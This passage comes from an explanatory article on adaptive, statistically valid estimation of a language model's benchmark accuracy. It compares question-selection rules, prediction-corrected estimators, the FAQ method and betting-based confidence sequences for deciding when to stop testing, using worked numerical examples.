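If the evaluator mixed up the groups and forecast 50% for the easier questions and 95% for the harder ones, p̄ would be 68%. The corrections would add nine points on average, so the estimate would still centre on 77%, but its half-width would be 6.4 points, worse than for a plain random sample. The bad forecasts leave larger gaps between forecast and result to estimate, and they also lead the evaluator to ask the wrong questions.

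With 400 draws, replacement and fixed forecasts, the methods compare as follows:

| Selection | Estimate | Centred on | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Plain average | 77% | ±4.1 |
| Uncertainty sampling | Plain average | 68% | ±4.6 |
| Uncertainty sampling | Weighted right answers | 77% | ±6.2 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 100% minus weighted wrong answers | 77% | ±3.5 |
| Uncertainty sampling | Prediction-corrected, good forecasts | 77% | ±3.2 |
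| Uncertainty sampling | Prediction-corrected, forecasts swapped | 77% | ±6.4 |

Weighting the right answers is the same as forecasting 0% for every question and then correcting, while weighting the wrong answers is the same as starting from a forecast of 100%. On a bank where the model gets 77% right, 100% is the better of these two crude forecasts, which explains the gap between those two rows.

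The correction still needs the weights. Suppose the evaluator had forecast 60% for the harder questions instead of 50%, making p̄ 81%. The correct adjustment is −4 points, which gives an estimate of 77%. A plain average of the surprises would be −6 points, giving 75%, because 60% of the sample comes from the harder group. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about this mistake and recommends designs in which every item has a known, nonzero probability of selection. Evaluators can easily do this with a benchmark because they decide which questions to ask.

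### The interval and its conditions

The 95% interval is θ̂ ± 1.96 σ̂/√n, where

σ̂² = average of {[z(i) − p(i)] / (N q(i))}² − average of (θ̃ − p̄)²

Both averages run over the n steps, and θ̃ is the sample average of z(i)/(N q(i)), which is the weighted share of right answers. The formula follows from the rule that a variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. The correction has a mean of θ − p̄, but the evaluator doesn't know θ, so they use θ̃ instead. For the example bank with good forecasts, σ̂² is about 0.109, and 1.96 × √(0.109/400) gives the ±3.2 points in the table.

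Each answer changes the later forecasts and selection probabilities, so the steps are not independent and the ordinary central limit theorem doesn't apply. Wu and colleagues use a version for martingales, which are running totals whose next change always has an expected value of zero given the past. By the proof above, the running total of φ − θ is a martingale.

This version of the theorem requires the average variance of a step to settle down as the sample grows, and no single step to account for a large part of the total error. A third, milder condition ensures that σ̂² approaches the true variance. The first is plausible when the forecasts stabilise after enough answers. The evaluator can secure the second by mixing in some uniform sampling:

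q(j) = τ/N + (1 − τ) × (probability under the preferred rule)

With τ = 0.05, every question has at least a twentieth of the probability it would have under uniform sampling, so no weight can exceed 20. The estimate is exactly unbiased for any number of questions, but the 95% coverage is approximate and becomes more accurate as the number grows.

### Sampling with and without replacement

Wu et al.'s original method puts each question back after asking it, so it can draw the same question again. Only about nine of 400 draws from the example bank are repeats, but about 330 of 2,500 are. The evaluator can store the answers to avoid paying for them again, but a repeat still uses up a draw without adding a new answer. Even 10,000 draws would leave a half-width of 0.6 points, whereas asking every question once would reduce it to zero.

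The obvious remedy is to set the selection probability of each asked question to zero, rescale the others and leave the rest of the procedure alone. But the formula then divides by a probability that the evaluator no longer used. In the two-question bank, suppose the evaluator forecasts 50% for both questions and picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. If A comes first, B is certain to come next, yet the old formula still divides by 0.2:

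φ = 0.5 − 0.5 / (2 × 0.2) = −0.75

If B comes first, the second φ is 0.81. Over many runs, the first step averages 0.50, which is correct, but the second averages −0.44. The final estimate therefore averages 3% for a model with an accuracy of 50%.

With a large question bank, the error is hard to notice at first, because few questions would have come up twice anyway. When Wu and colleagues tried this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, coverage fell well short of 95% at moderate and large budgets. The typical error of the estimate hardly improved either, so they recommended sampling with replacement.

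Nine months later, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, published a version that works without replacement. It makes two changes to the formula:

φ = [scores already seen + forecasts for the other questions] / N + [z(i) − p(i)] / (N q(i))

Known answers replace the forecasts for the questions already asked, and q(i) is now the actual probability of picking question i from those still unasked. The proof is the same as before, except that the correction only has to cover the unasked questions. In the two-question bank, the estimate after the second step is now exactly 50%, whichever question is asked first.

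The new version gave more precise estimates than the old one on both collections of language-model benchmarks. At low budgets, the basic formula sometimes underestimated the variance, so the new version adds a term that widens the interval slightly and fades as the sample grows. *CELEUS* (2026) had already used the same φ to build intervals that stay valid if the evaluator stops early.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines forecasts with the LURE weights. The method multiplies the forecasts by a number λ before subtracting them. Setting λ to 0 gives LURE, and a cautious evaluator might choose 0.5. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. Choosing λ from the answers introduces a bias, which disappears as the sample grows.

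### Very small selection probabilities

An estimate can be unbiased and still be wrong in nearly every run. In the example, the model gets 300 of the easier questions wrong. Suppose the evaluator had forecast a 99.999% chance of success on each of those 300, and everything else stayed the same. The √(p(1 − p)) rule would then give each of them a chance of about one in a million per draw, or about a hundredth of its chance under uniform sampling.

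With 400 draws, there is an 89% chance that none of the 300 comes up. The estimate then centres on 80% instead of 77%, with a half-width of about 2.5 points, and the interval misses the true accuracy more than half the time. If one does come up, its surprise of −1 has a weight of about 100, so that single answer lowers the estimate by 100/400, or 25 percentage points. The estimates average 77% over many runs because a few that are far too low offset the many that are 3 points too high, but an evaluator who makes only one run does not benefit from this averaging.

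Mixing in uniform sampling reduces the problem, but a small share may not be enough. With τ = 0.05, about half of the runs would still miss all 300 questions. With τ = 0.5, a typical run would include six of them, and each would lower the estimate by about half a point, but half of the budget would then go to questions picked uniformly at random instead of by the forecasts. *Active Testing* sets a floor at a fifth of the uniform probability, because a classifier's uncertainty sometimes understated its loss on a picture by orders of magnitude.

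Wu and colleagues had this problem when estimating the rate of credit card fraud. Their data had 142,404 transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent, and the initial model gave 39 of the fraudulent ones less than a 1% chance of being fraud. Even with τ = 0.5, their 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 64.6% of the time at a budget of 2.5% of the transactions, compared with 92.1% for uniform sampling. Fraud was so rare that a uniform sample of that size would have caught fewer than six cases on average. An evaluator may have the same problem with a strong model on an old benchmark, where the few remaining mistakes can be on questions that every earlier model answered correctly.

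In the extreme case, the evaluator always asks the single most uncertain question, so its selection probability is 1 and every other question's is 0. The correction for the chosen question is then (z − p)/N, which is at most 0.0001 on the example bank. The other questions have no valid weight because the evaluator could never have picked them. The estimate is therefore essentially the average forecast, as in an active surrogate estimator. On the example bank, all 400 questions asked would come from the harder group, so the evaluator would not directly observe any of the 300 mistakes among the easier questions.

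Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to make such a rule random. The evaluator can turn the uncertainty scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every question some chance of being picked, or pick uniformly some of the time and take the highest-scoring question otherwise. The second option makes the estimate unbiased again, but the estimate can be very imprecise. If the evaluator picks uniformly 10% of the time, only about 40 of the 400 questions carry real information about the rest of the bank, and even with good forecasts the half-width is about ±11 points. The √(p(1 − p)) rule, which spreads its probabilities over the whole bank, gave ±3.2 with the same forecasts and budget.

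## Rules for choosing the next question

A selection rule uses the current forecasts to assign each question j a probability q(j) of being selected. Unless stated otherwise, the figures for the example bank assume 400 draws with replacement. They also assume that the forecasts are correct, at 95% for each of the 6,000 easier questions and 50% for each of the 4,000 harder ones.

### Uniform selection

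Uniform sampling chooses each question with probability q(j) = 1/N. On average, 160 of the 400 questions come from the harder group. The 95% interval has a half-width of 4.1 points with the plain average and 3.5 points with the prediction-corrected estimate, which adds a weighted correction to the average forecast. Bad forecasts can't lead the evaluator to choose the wrong questions, because the rule doesn't use forecasts. The drawback is that about 240 questions come from the easier group, where the evaluator could have guessed the result 19 times out of 20.

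No rule can beat uniform random sampling if the evaluator cannot tell the unasked questions apart. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves this for a bank in which the model's correct answers are randomly distributed among the questions. Whichever question the evaluator asks next, the possible results have the same probabilities as under a uniform draw without replacement. An adaptive rule therefore needs other information, such as a response matrix or the wording of the questions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to their method, which becomes uniform sampling when its forecasts are constant and its selection probabilities are equal.

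### Most uncertain first

The simplest adaptive rule is to ask the question with the largest p(j)[1 − p(j)], which is the one whose forecast is closest to 50%. In the example, the evaluator never asks any of the easier questions and has to rely on the forecasts for that group. The rule is also a poor way to improve the forecasts, because it doesn't distinguish randomness in the model's answers from uncertainty due to the evaluator's limited knowledge of the model.

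In *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict a model's unknown answers from the known ones, and used it to compare selection rules on five benchmarks. With 100 questions from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, asking the most uncertain questions first gave an average error of 5.0 points, compared with 1.8 for uniform sampling with the same network. The uncertainty rule also did worse than uniform sampling on three of the other four benchmarks. The exception was a set of 80 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. Li and colleagues found that the rule explored too little, which they attributed to uncertainty estimates that didn't separate chance from ignorance about the model.

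### The square-root rule

The best rule for the prediction-corrected estimate follows from its variance. At each step, the evaluator adds [z(i) − p(i)] / (N q(i)) to the average forecast. If the forecasts are correct, the surprise z(j) − p(j) has a mean of zero and a variance of p(j)[1 − p(j)]. Averaging over which question comes up and whether the model gets it right, the variance of one step is

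V = Σ q(j) × p(j)[1 − p(j)] / (N q(j))² = (1/N²) Σ p(j)[1 − p(j)] / q(j)

Surprises at different steps are uncorrelated, so the variance of the final estimate is the average V divided by n. The evaluator can therefore minimise V separately at each step.

Raising q(j) shrinks that question's term in the sum, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so the increase has to come from other questions. A small increase in q(j) lowers V at a rate of p(j)[1 − p(j)] / (N² q(j)²). If that rate were higher for one question than for another, moving a little probability towards the first would reduce V. At the minimum the rates must all be equal, which requires

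q(j) ∝ √(p(j)[1 − p(j)])

where ∝ means "proportional to". Substituting this back gives the smallest possible variance:

V = [average of √(p(1 − p)) over the bank]²

For the example bank, this is (0.6 × 0.218 + 0.4 × 0.5)², or 0.109. On average, 242 of the 400 questions come from the harder group, the same number as in the best stratified sample.

Because of the square root, the selection probability falls fairly slowly as the forecast moves away from 50%. Compared with a question at 50%, a question with a 30% forecast is 92% as likely to be selected, one at 10% is 60% as likely, and one at 1% is still 20% as likely. Moderate forecast errors in the middle of the range therefore do little harm. Confident errors do much more, as with the 300 questions that the model got wrong after the evaluator had given it a 99.999% chance of success.

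Another common rule sets q(j) in proportion to min(p, 1 − p), the probability of the less likely outcome. This score falls much faster than the square-root score as p approaches 0 or 1. In the example, a harder question becomes ten times as likely to be drawn as an easier one, compared with 2.3 times under the square-root rule. About 348 of the 400 questions then come from the harder group, and the variance rises to 0.177, no better than a plain random sample that uses no forecasts. Drawing half of the questions uniformly reverses most of that increase, lowering the variance to 0.110. Wu and colleagues used this score, mixed with some uniform sampling, in the experiments for *Pro-Active Inference*.

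### Why the best rule depends on the estimate

Suppose the evaluator does not subtract forecasts and simply averages the weighted right answers, z(i)/(N q(i)). The variance of one step is now

V = (1/N²) Σ p(j)/q(j) − θ²

Only the sum depends on the selection probabilities. It has the same form as before, with p in place of p(1 − p), so the best rule is q(j) ∝ √p(j), which selects easier questions more often. A question that the model is certain to get right has no variance of its own, but its full score still goes into the weighted average because no forecast is subtracted. If the evaluator counts wrong answers instead, the best rule is q(j) ∝ √(1 − p(j)), which selects harder questions more often.

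The half-widths for the example bank, in percentage points, are:

| Selection in proportion to | Harder questions among 400 | Weighted right answers | 100% minus weighted wrong answers | Prediction-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 160 | ±4.1 | ±4.1 | ±3.5 |
| √p | 130 | ±3.9 | ±4.6 | ±3.8 |
| √(1 − p) | 271 | ±7.5 | ±3.4 | ±3.3 |
| √(p(1 − p)) | 242 | ±6.2 | ±3.5 | ±3.2 |
| 1 − p | 348 | ±14.3 | ±4.1 | ±4.1 |

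The last row is the rule that Kossen and colleagues proposed for active testing, applied to right-or-wrong marks. If the evaluator knew the loss on every item beforehand, sampling in proportion to the losses would give an estimate with no variance. In practice the losses are unknown, so Kossen and colleagues used the expected loss, which for a right-or-wrong mark is the chance of a mistake, 1 − p. But when the evaluator picks questions in proportion to 1 − p and weights the mistakes, the variance is θ(1 − θ), the same as in uniform sampling, whatever the values of p. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues recommend the root-mean-square loss instead, which here is √(1 − p).

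Two estimates that use the same forecasts can require different rules for choosing questions. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues put the average forecast inside the weighted term, so with λ = 1 the weights multiply z − p + p̄ instead of z − p. In the example, p̄ is 0.77, so this quantity averages 0.77 in both groups and varies only somewhat more among the harder questions. The square-root rule is therefore the wrong formula for this estimate. The best rule for a small sample draws about 173 of the 400 questions from the harder group, close to the 160 that uniform sampling would draw. The half-width is 3.5 points, barely better than under uniform sampling.

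### How much comes from prediction and how much from targeting

The prediction-corrected estimate with the square-root rule improves on a plain random sample in two ways. Subtracting the forecasts removes predictable differences between questions. Targeting then puts more of the budget where the remaining surprises are largest. In the example, the variance per question falls as follows:

| Method | Variance per question | Effective sample size of 400 questions |
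|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, plain average | 0.177 | 400 |
| Uniform sampling, correct forecasts | 0.129 | 551 |
| Square-root rule, correct forecasts | 0.109 | 648 |

Prediction accounts for 72% of the reduction. An evaluator with good forecasts could ask a random sample of questions, all chosen in advance, and still get most of the benefit.

The reduction from prediction equals the variance of p across the bank, and the reduction from targeting equals the variance of √(p(1 − p)). If half of the questions had a 30% chance of success and the other half 70%, correct forecasts would reduce the variance from 0.25 to 0.21. Targeting would not reduce it further, because both groups are equally unpredictable.

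Targeting is more useful when the model's result is nearly certain on most questions but not on a few. If a model had a 99% chance of answering each of 9,000 questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of another 1,000, forecasts would multiply the effective sample size by 1.64, and targeting would multiply it again by 1.74. Small selection probabilities are also most dangerous in this kind of question bank, so the evaluator has to be right about which questions are nearly certain.

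### The largest expected reduction in uncertainty

The square-root rule minimises the variance of the current step, but it does not account for what an answer would reveal about the rest of the bank. Wu and colleagues therefore use a second rule that favours the questions that would most reduce uncertainty about accuracy.

In their factor model, predicted accuracy depends on the model's vector u, which has covariance Σ. Let w(j) = p(j)[1 − p(j)], and let g be the average of w(j)v(j) over the bank. The vector g measures how much predicted accuracy changes when each component of u changes, so the variance of predicted accuracy is approximately gᵀΣg. Combining this with the earlier update for Σ gives the reduction from asking question j:

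d(j) = w(j) [v(j)ᵀΣg]² / [1 + w(j) v(j)ᵀΣv(j)]

The term v(j)ᵀΣg is the covariance between the question's log-odds and the model's accuracy on the whole bank. A question scores highly if it tests strengths that are still uncertain and that matter for many other questions.

The earlier example with mathematics and law shows the difference from the square-root rule. Suppose half of the bank is ordinary mathematics questions, with v = (1, 0), and the other half is law questions, with v = (0, 1). Before the first answer, predicted accuracy has a standard deviation of about 19 points. By the formula, an ordinary mathematics question would reduce the variance of predicted accuracy by 16%. Question A, which sharply separates strong from weak models, would reduce it by 65%, and question B, the near coin toss, by 0.2%. All three have a forecast of 50%, so the square-root rule treats them alike. However,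 the formula overrates very sharp questions. An exact update of u for question A would reduce the variance by about 43% rather than 65%.

In the bank of 10,000 questions, the evaluator already knows the model's chance of success on each question, so d(j) is zero for all of them. Suppose instead that the evaluator is unsure of the model's overall level, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds, or about 5 percentage points of accuracy. One answer to a harder question would then remove 3.8% of the variance, and one answer to an easier question would remove 0.8%. Selecting questions in proportion to d(j) would take 77% of them from the harder group, while always asking the question with the largest d(j) would take all of them from that group.

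The rule's weakness is that it accounts only for uncertainty that the factor model can represent. Question B counts as much toward the final accuracy as question A. If a thousand questions were like B, the evaluator would rarely check them, and any error in their forecasts would either go uncorrected or enter the estimate with very large weights.

Li and colleagues tested a related rule, which picks the question expected to provide the most information about their network's hidden description of the model. They could run it only on their two smallest benchmarks, because it requires a separate calculation for every candidate question after every answer. Its error was higher than uniform sampling's on both, at 1.0 points against 0.5 on AlpacaEval and 6.6 against 5.2 on Chatbot Arena. They suspected that poor uncertainty estimates were the cause, since both benchmarks had little training data.

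### Learned policies

An evaluator can train a rule on earlier models, whose answers are already known, instead of deriving one. Li and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices and learns from the rewards. At each step, a second neural network selects the next question based on the answers so far and the first network's predictions and uncertainties. After each answer during training, it receives a reward equal to the drop in average squared prediction error on the questions not yet asked.

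On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a policy that was rewarded only at the end and wasn't given predictions or their uncertainties had an error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.2 for uniform sampling. Adding this information reduced the policy's error to 2.9, and rewarding every answer reduced it to 1.8.

The full comparison also separates prediction from selection. The figures are average errors in points, and the final column uses the same predictor as the one before it:

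| Benchmark | Questions asked | Uniform, no predictions | Uniform, with predictions | Learned policy, with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 100 of 805 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| HELM-Lite | 200 of 13,021 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 200 of 28,659 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| MMLU | 100 of 14,042 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 40 of 80 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 |

On the first four benchmarks, as in the worked example, adding predictions reduced the error more than then adding the learned policy did. The difference is probably somewhat inflated on MMLU, because the official score weights 57 subjects equally and a random sample of 100 questions includes at most one question from many of them, which hurts the estimate without predictions. On Chatbot Arena, predictions made uniform sampling worse. That dataset compares pairs drawn from only six models, which leaves little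 history to learn from.

The learned policy's questions work best with the predictor it was trained with. Li and colleagues compared these questions with the 100 MMLU questions in tinyBenchmarks, a fixed subset chosen with item response theory. The policy's questions gave a smaller error than the fixed subset when Li and colleagues' own network was the predictor (1.3 points against 1.6), but a larger error with the item response model from tinyBenchmarks (2.8 against 2.2). Without any predictor, the policy's questions gave an error of 5.0 points, worse than a random sample.

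In the example bank, the reward would favour harder questions, because each one removes more prediction error. But with correct forecasts, the predicted accuracy is already within about 0.36 points of the true value, and asking 400 harder questions would reduce that only to 0.34. The reward measures errors on individual answers, many of which cancel out in the total. A reward based on the error in overall accuracy would match the evaluator's goal more closely.

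At test time, the policy always takes its top choice, so there are no random selection probabilities to use in correcting the estimate or building a valid interval. The evaluator has to trust that a policy trained on old models suits the new one. To test this, Li and colleagues trained it on proprietary models and tested it on open ones for HELM-Lite, and did the reverse for AlpacaEval. The policy still worked, but it needed more questions to reach the same error. They also withheld all history for 15 of the 57 MMLU subjects. The policy beat the other rules there too, though its errors were larger than with the full history.

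### Factorized Active Querying

Wu and colleagues' complete method, Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), combines the factor model and the prediction-corrected estimate with a hybrid selection rule. The rule chooses questions to improve the forecasts early on, and later uses those forecasts to choose questions that reduce the variance.

Let h₁ be the probabilities from the square-root rule and h₂ those from the uncertainty-reduction score d(j), each rescaled to add up to 1. For question t out of a budget of n, the evaluator computes

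α = max(0, 1 − t/(ρn))

β = β₀ × min(1, t/(γn))

h(j) = [(1 − α) h₁(j) + α h₂(j)]^β

and then rescales h to add up to 1. Mixing in a uniform share τ gives the selection probabilities and limits the largest possible weight.

The weight α on exploration starts near 1 and reaches zero after a fraction ρ of the budget has been used. The exponent β controls tempering, which pulls the selection probabilities closer together. At β = 0 the probabilities are all equal, and at β = 1 the scores have their full effect. Tempering keeps the evaluator from relying too much on the scores early on, when the forecasts still describe an average earlier model.

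With a budget of 400, ρ = 0.5, γ = 0.25, β₀ = 1 and τ = 0.05, the evaluator would start by drawing almost uniformly from the example bank, taking about 40% of questions from the harder group. If they are unsure of the model's overall level, as before, that share would rise to about two thirds by question 100. From question 200 onwards, exploration has ended and the share is 59%.

Wu and colleagues chose the four settings by testing combinations on the newest fifth of the earlier models and keeping the combination that gave the narrowest intervals. β₀ = 1 and τ = 0.05 worked well across budgets, while the best ρ and γ varied more. Tuning requires those models' answers, which don't count towards the budget for a new model, so the method makes most sense for an organisation that evaluates many models on the same benchmark.

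### How FAQ performed

The test used about 2,200 earlier models as historical data and about 2,200 newer ones as the models to evaluate. One question bank was MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions. The other combined five benchmarks covering reasoning, science, mathematics and instruction-following, with 9,574 questions. Wu and colleagues tried ten budgets, from 2.5% to 25% of each bank.

Wu and colleagues compared FAQ with uniform sampling and with several methods that go through the questions in a fixed order and decide at random whether to ask each one. These baselines used either no forecasts or each question's average score among earlier models. Their selection probabilities were equal or followed either the square-root rule or min(p, 1 − p). For each budget, Wu and colleagues reported the baseline that did best on the test models, which favored the baselines over FAQ.

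With a complete response matrix, FAQ's effective sample size was 4 to 5 times that of uniform sampling and 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the best baseline. For example, it was 7,515 at a budget of 1,500 questions on MMLU-Pro. Coverage stayed close to 95%, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets, and showed no trend with a model's release date or accuracy. The calculations for all 2,200 models at one budget took less than a minute on a single H100 GPU.

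The comparison with uniform sampling may be too favourable to FAQ. Wu and colleagues' formula for that baseline divides the number of right answers by the planned budget, even though the number of questions asked varies from run to run. Applied as written, it gives an estimate with a variance of about θ/n at small budgets, whereas an ordinary sample mean has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/n. For a model with 50% accuracy, that difference alone would double the measured gain. Subtracting forecasts largely avoids the problem, so the comparison with the best baseline is more reliable.

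The gain over uniform sampling depends on how well past results predict the new model's results. Wu and colleagues divided the new models into quarters by how many of their results on the five-benchmark bank the factor model predicted correctly before it was given any of their answers. At a budget of 7.5%, the effective sample size was 5.4 times that of uniform sampling in the best-predicted quarter, where the factor model got 80% of results right, and 2.6 times in the worst-predicted quarter, where it got 66% right. Coverage was between 94.6% and 94.9% in every quarter.

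As the response matrix became sparser, the advantage shrank, and with 0.1% of the cells left it was small. Systematic gaps did less harm than might be expected. The table gives the effective sample size on the five-benchmark bank as a multiple of uniform sampling:

| Change to the history | Budget 2.5% | Budget 7.5% | Budget 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Qwen2.5 or QwQ models, tested on that family | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
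| Newest half of the earlier models removed | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 5% of all recorded results flipped at random | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

The best baseline never exceeded 2.3 in these tests. The history with flipped results did slightly better than the clean one, possibly because the noise made extreme forecasts less confident.

Wu and colleagues also tried FAQ on GPQA without fitting the factor model to any earlier GPQA results. For each GPQA question, they averaged the vectors of the eight MMLU-Pro questions with the most similar text. The effective sample size was at most 1.32 times that of uniform sampling, and tuning still required answers from 443 other models. If the uniform baseline had the extra variance described above, that variance could account for most or all of this small gain.

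### When the older method wins

The baselines had weaker forecasts than FAQ, so the main comparison can't show how much the choice of questions contributed. Wu and colleagues therefore used FAQ's factor model in an older method, sequential active inference, which Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2024. That method goes through the question bank in a fixed order and can only ask or skip each question as it comes up.

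FAQ produced clearly narrower intervals than the older method when the budget was below about 10% of the bank. At larger budgets, the older method's intervals were narrower by similar margins. Wu and colleagues suggest three reasons. FAQ can select informative questions at the start, which helps most when the budget is small. It also samples with replacement, so at larger budgets it wastes draws on repeats, whereas the older method considers each question only once. Finally, the tuned version of FAQ often kept a uniform share of only 5%, while the older method did best with 75%. Once the forecasts have settled, the evaluator learns little more about the model by concentrating on a few questions, and doing so makes some of the weights larger.

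The later version of FAQ's estimator samples without replacement, so it never repeats a question. In *Pro-Active Inference*, it was more efficient than the older method in the vast majority of settings across eight datasets when both used the same predictor and uncertainty score. Compared with simpler methods, including uniform sampling, the extra adaptivity sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also found that concentrated selection can backfire. They counted how many questions an evaluator needs before an interval that stays valid under repeated checking becomes narrow enough. No selection rule was best on all five kinds of synthetic data they tried. With one of their two ways of building the interval, uniform sampling was competitive on all five. Learning about the new model was slowest when it differed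 most from the earlier ones. One of their rules mixes uniform sampling with FAQ's uncertainty-reduction rule, starting with FAQ's rule and increasing the uniform share as answers come in. Another increases the uniform share once the forecasts have settled and most questions look similarly easy, because there is then little left to target.

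## Deciding when to stop asking

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, where the evaluator chooses the number of questions in advance, asks them all and reports the interval. A random sample needs about 425 questions to reach ±4 points if the model's accuracy is 77%, but only 114 if it is 95%. Because the evaluator doesn't yet know the accuracy, a safe budget is 600, which is enough for the worst case of 50%. Using forecasts makes the right budget even harder to choose. With the prediction-corrected estimate and the square-root rule, the example bank needs about 260 questions if the forecasts are good and about 1,000 if the evaluator has mixed up the two groups.

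The alternative is to keep asking until the interval is narrow enough. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied this to 206 vision-language models on six benchmarks. Stopping at ±2.5 points saved 80% of the questions. A fixed sample would achieve most of that saving too, but the stopping rule adjusts the sample size to suit each model. It can also end a test early when the evaluator needs only a rough answer. When Arviv and colleagues stopped testing any model that was clearly below 60 points and measured the rest to within ±2, they used 30% of the questions, instead of the 50% needed without the cutoff.

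### Why repeated checking causes errors

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has 95% coverage at a single sample size chosen in advance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 75%, and an evaluator checks the interval after every 100 questions and stops as soon as it excludes 75%. Each check has a 5% chance of excluding the true value. If the sample mean is roughly normal, the chance of at least one wrong exclusion is 8% with two checks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. An evaluator who drew questions with replacement and kept checking indefinitely would be certain to exclude the true value eventually.

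Stopping when the interval is narrow does less harm than stopping when it excludes a particular value, because the width is only weakly related to whether the estimate is too high or too low. But it can fail badly early on. A model with 95% accuracy has a 21% chance of getting all of its first 30 questions right. The estimated standard error is then zero, so an evaluator who checks at that point would stop and report 100% accuracy. A reasonable minimum sample size largely prevents this.

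Arviv and colleagues handle repeated checks with Pocock's correction, a method from clinical trials. It widens the interval by the same factor at every check, so that the overall chance of an error at any check is 5%. With five checks, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.41, and the half-width after 400 questions from the example bank rises from 4.1 to 5.1 points. The evaluator must set the number of checks in advance, and the calculation still relies on the normal curve.

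### Betting against each possible accuracy

A confidence sequence removes both restrictions. It is a series of intervals, one after each answer, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true accuracy. The evaluator can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop for any reason.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build such a sequence from imaginary bets. For every candidate accuracy m between 0 and 100%, the evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that m is wrong. With uniform sampling, each answer z multiplies the wealth by

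1 + λ(z − m)

where λ is the size of the bet. A positive λ is a bet that the accuracy is higher than m, and a negative λ is a bet that it is lower. The evaluator chooses λ before each answer, using any earlier answers, and keeps it small enough that the wealth can't become negative.

If m is the true accuracy, z − m averages zero, so the bet neither gains nor loses on average. If m is wrong, a sensible bet gains in the long run. The evaluator discards a candidate m when the wealth in its game reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 95% confidence sequence. The remaining candidates form the interval.

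The threshold of 20 works because of Ville's inequality. Suppose the evaluator stops betting against the true accuracy as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The game is fair, so the average wealth cannot exceed 1. If more than one run in 20 reached a wealth of 20, those runs alone would bring the average above 1. The chance of ever discarding the true accuracy is therefore at most 5%, however many questions the evaluator asks.

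Suppose the model answers the first question correctly, the second incorrectly and the third correctly. For simplicity, the bets stay the same throughout:

| Candidate | Bet λ | After a right answer | After a wrong answer | After another right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 77% (true) | +1 | 1.23 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 90% | −1 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 1.54 |

For the 50% candidate, a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5. Three answers are too few to discard either candidate. If the model keeps getting 77% of its questions right, the wealth will typically pass 20 after about 20 questions for the 50% candidate and about 45 for the 90% candidate.

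Candidates close to the true accuracy take many more questions to discard. Discarding 73% would typically take about 710 questions, even if the evaluator knew the best bet. A fixed sample gives ±4 points with 425, so being free to stop at any time requires more questions when the goal is a precise estimate. That freedom is more useful when the answer may become obvious early. For example, an evaluator who only needs to know whether this model exceeds 60% could typically stop after about 46 questions with the best bet.

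Confidence sequences don't rely on a normal approximation, so they also work for small samples and very accurate models. If a model gets all of its first 50 questions right, even the largest bets couldn't rule out any candidate accuracy above about 94%.

The evaluator can also ask each question only once. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) describes a general way to adapt the method to this by adjusting each candidate after every draw. In the example bank, a candidate of 50% means 5,000 right answers in total. If the model has got 308 of the first 400 questions right, it must get 4,692 of the remaining 9,600 right for that candidate to be true, so the next bet is against 48.9% instead of 50%. Near the end of the bank, some candidates become impossible. For example, 60% is impossible after 6,930 right answers, because it would mean a total of only 6,000.

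### Confidence sequences with adaptive sampling

When the evaluator is more likely to pick some questions than others, the expected value of the raw score z is no longer θ. Hsu and Shekhar therefore replace z with φ, the single-step value in the prediction-corrected estimate, so each answer multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(φ − m). The expected value of φ is θ even if the forecasts are bad, so betting against the true accuracy still has no expected gain.

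The second construction uses reverse information projection (RIPr). For each candidate m, the evaluator finds the set of question-by-question probabilities closest to the current forecasts among all sets that average m. The evaluator then multiplies the wealth by the observed answer's probability under the forecasts, divided by its probability under that closest set.

Suppose questions in the example bank are sampled uniformly, and the forecasts of 95% for the easier questions and 50% for the harder ones are correct. For a candidate accuracy of 70%, the closest alternative gives the easier questions a 91% chance of a right answer and the harder ones a 38.5% chance. A right answer to a harder question then multiplies the wealth by 0.50/0.385, or 1.30, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.50/0.615, or 0.81. When the forecasts are correct, no other valid construction makes the logarithm of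 the wealth grow faster on average under the same selection rule.

Hsu and Shekhar also derive a growth-oriented rule for choosing questions. The best questions for discarding one candidate may not be the best for another, so they focus on the two ends of the current interval. The rule sets the selection probabilities to maximise the slower of the two expected growth rates. In a simplified version of the betting construction, it can reduce to the square-root rule.

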